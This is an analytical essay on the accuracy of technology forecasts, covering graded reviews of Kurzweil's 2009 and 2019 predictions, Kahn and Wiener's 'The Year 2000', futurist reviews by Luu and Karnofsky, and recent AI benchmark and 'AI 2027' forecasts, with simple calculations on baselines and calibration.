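A similar gap can open after the machines are in use, when people extrapolate from what AI does to what it will change. Programming is a good place to measure it, because both the work and its products leave public records. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of software by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. MIT Sloan (September 2026) reports their findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

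A forecaster who had correctly predicted a near tripling of coding activity, and assumed that finished software would keep pace, would have overestimated the growth in releases sixfold. The reason may be that writing code is only one part of producing software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the effect of such bottlenecks in 1967. If a share s of a job becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

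1 / (1 − s + s/k).

With k = 2.8, an overall gain of 1.3 implies that s is about 0.36, which would mean coding had taken up a little over a third of the time needed for a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56% until the other work sped up too.

The cause may instead be that some of the extra code has little value or belongs to unfinished projects. The 180% figure is also the largest effect the economists found, not the average. Downloads also depend on how much use people have for new software, which is limited however quickly programmers release it.

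## How futurists' dated predictions turned out

A dated prediction about everyday life tests all four premises at once. Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated predictions, and people have graded the ones for 2009 and 2019.

### Kurzweil's grades for himself

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He graded the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). Of the 147 he counted, he judged 115 (78%) entirely correct, 12 (8%) essentially correct, 17 (12%) partially correct and 3 (2%) wrong. The first two groups add up to the 86% that his admirers often quote. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, which he considered fair because the book dated its predictions by decade.

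Kurzweil had given his predictions a higher score nine months earlier, in January. The blogger Michael Anissimov had listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong, and Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total. By October he had counted 39 more predictions in the same book, but he put only 25 of the additional ones in his top two grades.

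Kurzweil complained that critics like Anissimov pick out a few failures and ignore everything he got right. He had a point, since seven wrong predictions are weak evidence about a list of more than a hundred. Having other people grade the whole list would answer his complaint.

### Grades from volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an assessment of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He began by grading ten of them, chosen at random. He judged five at least partly true and four at least partly false, and couldn't classify the last. Readers who graded the same ten gave lower scores. One counted a prediction as true only if every part of it was, and gave Kurzweil one or two out of ten.

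For the full assessment, Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on the forum LessWrong and on a Reddit page about the future. Nine volunteers each received the statements in a different random order and graded between 10 and 172 of them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. His post on the method, *Assessing Kurzweil*, lists their instructions. They were to allow each prediction two extra years to come true, until the end of 2011, ignore how obvious it seemed, and give no benefit of the doubt to ambiguous wording. They were also to ask whether somebody who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it, which rules out predictions that make sense only in hindsight.

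The companion post with the results, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, reports that 42% of the volunteers' verdicts were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group graded the statements through Youtopia, a website that gave people points for volunteering. They rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record.

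In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom graded every statement. He told them to judge the world as it was in 2019, so that the sudden move to remote teaching and meetings during the pandemic wouldn't count in Kurzweil's favour. Slashdot reported the outcome: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

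| Who graded | Year predicted | Number of predictions | Share in the top two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong | 2009 | 10, drawn at random | 50% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% |

The drop from 42% to 24% suggests that Kurzweil's predictions got worse as he looked further ahead, though the two exercises also used different volunteers, and the 2019 predictions got no two-year extension. The volunteers may also have been mistaken about the facts, since many people don't know what is already on sale. A comment under the 2009 results suggests checking this by showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence for each prediction and seeing how many change their minds, but nobody seems to have tried it.

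The low scores are harder to blame on hostility. The first group came from forums full of people who take technological change seriously, and Armstrong praised Kurzweil for writing down his predictions with dates, which few forecasters do. He also suspected that most people's predictions from 1999 would have done much worse.

### What counts as one prediction

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half, which required no foresight, true. The prediction is 50% right if graded as two statements, but wrong if graded as one.

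The opposite problem arises when one mistake appears in several statements. The 2019 volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they marked false. All five concern virtual reality or remote presence: three-dimensional images in ordinary phone calls, projections that people mistake for someone in the room, and artificial touch so convincing that couples often prefer it even when they are together. Kurzweil made roughly one error, overestimating how fast virtual reality would improve, but it counted as five false predictions.

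Such overlaps make the percentages less certain. The standard error of a 24% score would be about 4 percentage points if the 105 statements were independent, but closer to 10 if they express about 20 separate ideas.

### Loopholes

John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, argued in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that hardly anything could prove them wrong. He began with a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said computers would disappear by 2010, becoming small enough to be embedded in clothing and surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. If it meant phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it was already happening when Kurzweil spoke, because the BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

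Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use by 2009. In his January 2010 reply to Anissimov, he defended this by claiming that "many if not most" semiconductors were already made this way. Rennie countered with a projection from a 2008 market survey that stacked chips would not reach about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest until 2015. By October, Kurzweil had narrowed his claim to most of the chips in camera sensors and tiny mechanical devices, but he still denied that the prediction was false.

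Kurzweil's prediction that people would commonly use software to translate phone calls has a similar history. By his own account, nobody could buy such a product in June 2009. Several translation apps for smartphones appeared before the end of the year, and he counted them toward the prediction. Someone who started a company in 1999 to serve the market he predicted for 2009 would have waited most of the decade for customers, which is the kind of failure Armstrong's question about profit is meant to detect.

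Kurzweil's defence was that critics misread him. He thought it unfair to restrict "personal computer" to machines sold under that name, since a music player clipped to a sleeve is both personal and a computer. He also defended a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye, pointing out that a few existed and that he had never said they would be common. Each defence is reasonable on its own, but the first relies on a loose reading of his words and the second on a strict one. Rennie objected to this combination. In a later reply to Rennie, Kurzweil emphasised the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted into Rennie's article by mistake.

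A simple calculation shows how much a free choice of readings can help. Suppose a vague statement has four defensible readings, each with an independent 40% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%.

A grader who decides in advance what a prediction means would score the forecaster at about 40%, while one who accepts any reading that fits the outcome would give a score of 87%. Real readings of a sentence overlap, so the effect would normally be smaller, but it always favours the forecaster.

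### Did the extrapolated quantities do better?

Kurzweil regards the exponential graphs as his most important predictions. If he is right about them, his forecasts of quantities should have been more accurate than his forecasts of how people would use the technology.

His computing forecasts started well but became less accurate. He predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. Graphics cards costing around $300 could do that by 2008, but only for work that splits into many parallel pieces. A PC's main processor performed less than a tenth as many calculations per second. He also expected a supercomputer fast enough to match his estimate for a human brain by 2010, but it arrived three years late.

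For 2019, Kurzweil predicted the same speed, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, from a machine costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars, or about $6,000 in 2019. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an expensive Apple desktop that reached 11 trillion calculations per second, and puts the shortfall at about a factor of 1,000. The desktop was a poor choice, because graphics cards offered far more computing for the money. Five of the fastest gaming cards cost about $6,000 and together performed roughly 65 trillion calculations per second, which reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 300. The 2023 figure in Kurzweil's own later chart implies about 8 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $6,000, which is still 25 times too few, four years after the deadline. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, the pace he now gives, his twenty-year forecast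 will come true in about 2029, ten years late.

Kurzweil also treated human lifespan as an exponential trend, and those predictions were much less accurate. In his 2001 essay he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year, and the rate didn't increase. His 1999 book predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019, when it was about 79 in the United States. He based his computing curve on a century of machines, but the record of lifespans didn't show the acceleration he described, so there was less reason to trust his extrapolation.

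The predictions about uses also had mixed results. Those about virtual reality failed completely. In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's 2009 results observed that Kurzweil had done better on software. By then, people could use live captions and machine translation in conversation, and neural networks were in wide use. Few people would have predicted this from the speech and translation programs of 1999. Kurzweil did worse on biology and computer materials. For example, he expected carbon nanotube circuits, but manufacturers still use silicon.

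The statements that the 2019 volunteers rated most accurate have little to do with trend curves. The top one was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The second was that people would use almost unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major political problem, because databases would record nearly everything a person did. The first is only a prediction that an old problem would persist. The second is more impressive for 1999, and making it required some understanding of politics and business as well as computers.

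These examples favour the computing forecasts, which were years late, whereas some predicted uses haven't arrived at all. But the examples are too few, and too easy to cherry-pick, to settle the question. Armstrong published the average grade for every 2019 statement in *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, so anyone can sort them. But very few of the 105 statements contain a number, and the grading scale doesn't distinguish predictions that come true late from those that never do. A prediction about computer speed that comes true in 2029 would count as false for 2019, and so would a prediction of fully convincing artificial touch that nobody ever builds.

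Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil is basically right but early. If everything happens ten years later than he predicts, his 1999 predictions for 2029 will come true in 2039. If everything takes twice as long, they will come true in 2059. One reader of the 2019 results gave the ten-year delay a 15% chance and the doubling 25%. Armstrong expected neither, and instead expected some predictions to be right, some premature and some wrong. In any case, checking again later will make Kurzweil look more accurate, because most of his predictions describe inventions, and an invention that arrives late usually stays. His score can therefore rise for decades even if all his dates were wrong.

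### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

Kurzweil is only one forecaster, and he chose the field he knew best. The 1967 book *The Year 2000* provides a wider test. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became the leading futurist of his day, wrote it with Anthony Wiener, and in it they listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, had eight experts from industry and universities independently grade the list of 100 forecasts. The grades were 1 ("Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?", as in what were they thinking). About 45 of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computing and satellite broadcasts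 to homes did best, while those of human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% were correct in computers and communication, but less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to trends that Kahn and Wiener could already see in 1967. Computing and communication had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and each fall in cost let more people experiment, which kept the trend going.

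This is the best evidence in the section that a sustained trend helps a forecaster predict events as well as quantities, but it has two weaknesses. The 100 forecasts were spread over nine fields, or about eleven in each, so a different verdict on one forecast would move a typical field's score by about nine points. Albright also proposed the explanation after seeing which field had done best. As far as his summary shows, he didn't first measure how steady the trend was in each field and then check whether the steadier ones had better forecasts. Computing may be easier to predict for some other reason, such as having fewer safety rules than medicine.

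Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, accepted Albright's grades and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the list. This may be a weaker claim than predicting that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, so Muehlhauser also used the book's second list, of 25 less likely innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. The innovations on the main list were supposed to be more likely than these, so Kahn and Wiener must have given them probabilities above 83%.

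The cost of that confidence can be worked out with the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts. It is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave all 100 innovations a 90% chance, and saw 45 of them happen, would score 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would score 0.25. On this reading, Kahn and Wiener's list contained a lot of good ideas and their confidence made it worse than no forecast at all. Muehlhauser notes that they also described the book as a framework for speculation and denied that it was an attempt to predict, so it may be a little unfair to hold them to 90%.

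### Calculation, judgement and lead time

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) compared forecasts by many people and tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only two, the forecasting method and the lead time, had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were more accurate than those made with qualitative ones, as were forecasts with shorter lead times.

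That supports trusting a forecaster who calculates, but Fye and colleagues also found that while quantitative methods were the most accurate about when an event would happen, methods that relied on experts produced the most forecasts of events that happened at all. Kurzweil uses his curves to predict both when computing will reach a certain price and whether cheaper computing will bring convincing virtual touch. A forecaster can get the first from a curve, but somebody who knows the field may be a better guide to the second.

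Forecasters may also choose the method to suit the subject. They can use a quantitative method only for technologies with recorded data, and those technologies may be easier to predict by any method. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, and Fye and colleagues couldn't explain why from their data. They also found that forecasters put events too late as often as too early. Kurzweil's failed predictions, by contrast, nearly always put events too early, and a forecaster could correct for such a consistent error.

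### A harsh review and a mild one

Two 2022 reviews of futurists as a group reached nearly opposite conclusions. In one, the programmer Dan Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough and clear enough. He rated the physicist Michio Kaku 3% accurate, the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, and Kurzweil 7%, using Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Several other futurists' predictions were too vague to grade.

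Luu blames the methods of the futurists who did badly. They tended to apply one or two big ideas to every subject, despite knowing little about those subjects, and didn't study their past mistakes. He thinks Kurzweil looked at the shape of the computing curve and ignored how chips work. Luu recalls that around 2000, semiconductor engineers widely expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and that lecturers were telling undergraduates so.

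For contrast, Luu chose people he remembered as good forecasters. The software engineer Steve Yegge got 50% of his predictions right, and early Microsoft leaders, including Bill Gates, predicted very accurately which technologies would matter. All of them knew their field in depth. Luu acknowledges that choosing them from memory may have biased the comparison. People remember forecasters who turned out to be right, and just as many well-informed engineers may have made forecasts that failed.

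Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thought futurists' record looked "fine". He had commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke did clearly better than Heinlein, who had often been confident and wrong. Karnofsky had a stake in the answer because his argument that this century may be the most important in history relies on long-range forecasts of AI.

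Karnofsky and Luu disagree less than their verdicts suggest. They graded different people, and Luu was much stricter about vague or partly correct statements. Karnofsky wanted to know whether forecasting decades ahead is hopeless, while Luu wanted to know whose methods are worth copying. A forecaster who gets even a third of his bold predictions right shows that such forecasting isn't hopeless, but his methods are a poor model.

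### Recent forecasts of AI

AI forecasts from the past few years are easier to grade, because many predict scores on a specific test by a specific date. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict the best AI results on several tests by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model in 2021 scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13%, and the result was 50%. On a broad test of academic knowledge they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. Progress was slower than they predicted on a test of how well image-recognition programs resist deliberate tampering.

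The Forecasting Research Institute found the same caution in a tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced such results in July 2025. Across four questions about AI performance on tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. In 2026 the institute found that the median expert was still underestimating progress on benchmarks, which suggests that forecasters haven't fully corrected for their caution.

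These failures don't prove that a fitted curve would have done better. MATH was new in 2021 and had almost no past scores to extend. The questions also covered the tests AI companies cared about most, so progress on them was probably faster than average.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The scenario, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and others, describes month by month how AI might overtake people by the end of 2027. It extrapolated trends, including METR's time horizon, and assumed that some would accelerate. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

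At 65% of the expected pace, nine months produce roughly six months of the expected progress. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If the slower pace continued, that would take 35 months, until around March 2028. Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2019 is also on course to take 50% longer than he expected, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

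Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, as Kurzweil did, but it was harder for them to grade generously because their scenario gave figures for particular months. They reported that events were behind the scenario's schedule. However, their grade covers less than a year, and the scenario's boldest claims are about what happens later, once AI systems do most AI research.

### What would an informed guess have scored?

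These percentages don't measure forecasters' skill, because the graders didn't know how often an informed person would have been right about the same statements. Kurzweil's 42% could easily reflect more insight than the 100% that the economist Bryan Caplan got in Luu's review, because Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions and so usually wins if nothing dramatic happens.

If a is a forecaster's accuracy and b is the accuracy of an informed guess, the share of the possible improvement that the forecaster achieved is

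(a − b) / (1 − b).

For Kurzweil's 2009 predictions, 42% of which were right, this comes to 36% if an informed guess would have been right 10% of the time, and 11% if it would have been right 35% of the time. If it would have been right half the time, the result is −16%, meaning a reader in 1999 would have done better with informed guesses than with the book. For his 2019 predictions, 24% of which were right, the result is 16% if an informed guess would have been right 10% of the time, and 5% if it would have been right 20% of the time.

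Armstrong wrote that even 30% was well above chance, because the predictions weren't simple yes-or-no questions. When a reader asked how to calculate the chance rate, the reply was that the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to do it properly. Muehlhauser had the same difficulty with *The Year 2000*, because nobody had polled experts in 1967 about its 100 innovations.

It is hard to judge in hindsight how predictable an outcome was. Kurzweil's admirers often mention that his 1990 book foresaw ordinary people using portable computers to reach worldwide networks of information. Rennie replied that the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, and that about 750,000 Americans subscribed to online services. An informed person in 1990 might well have expected such services to spread, but another might have predicted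 the opposite, because the *New York Times* had reported in 1987 that the idea was failing in the United States.

Readers of Armstrong's posts proposed several remedies. One was to show some raters a prediction and others its opposite. If raters judged both a vague statement and its opposite mostly true, they would be seeing what they expected to see, as people do with horoscopes. Another was to have non-experts mark which of a futurist's new predictions they believed, then compare their record with the futurist's once the dates had passed. One reader had accidentally done something like this in high school by noting agreement or disagreement in the margins of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but had left the book at home when leaving for college. Even this comparison would give Kurzweil too little credit, because thinking of a possibility can be harder than judging one that somebody else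 has written down.

One unusual suggestion was to use a psychic as the control group. Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to perceive the future by "remote viewing", published a book of dated predictions in 1998. He predicted that the average computer in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory. New home computers in 1998 commonly had 32 or 64 megabytes, and doubling that every two years gives one to two gigabytes by 2008. This simple extrapolation is close to what ordinary machines had, while McMoneagle's figure was too low by a factor of about ten.

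Plain exponential growth would also have been a fair baseline for Kurzweil. To test whether his accelerating curve improved on it, one can extend both from 1999 and compare them with what happened. There is no comparable rule for predicting when people will prefer artificial touch to the real thing, and most of the statements Armstrong's volunteers graded were of that kind.
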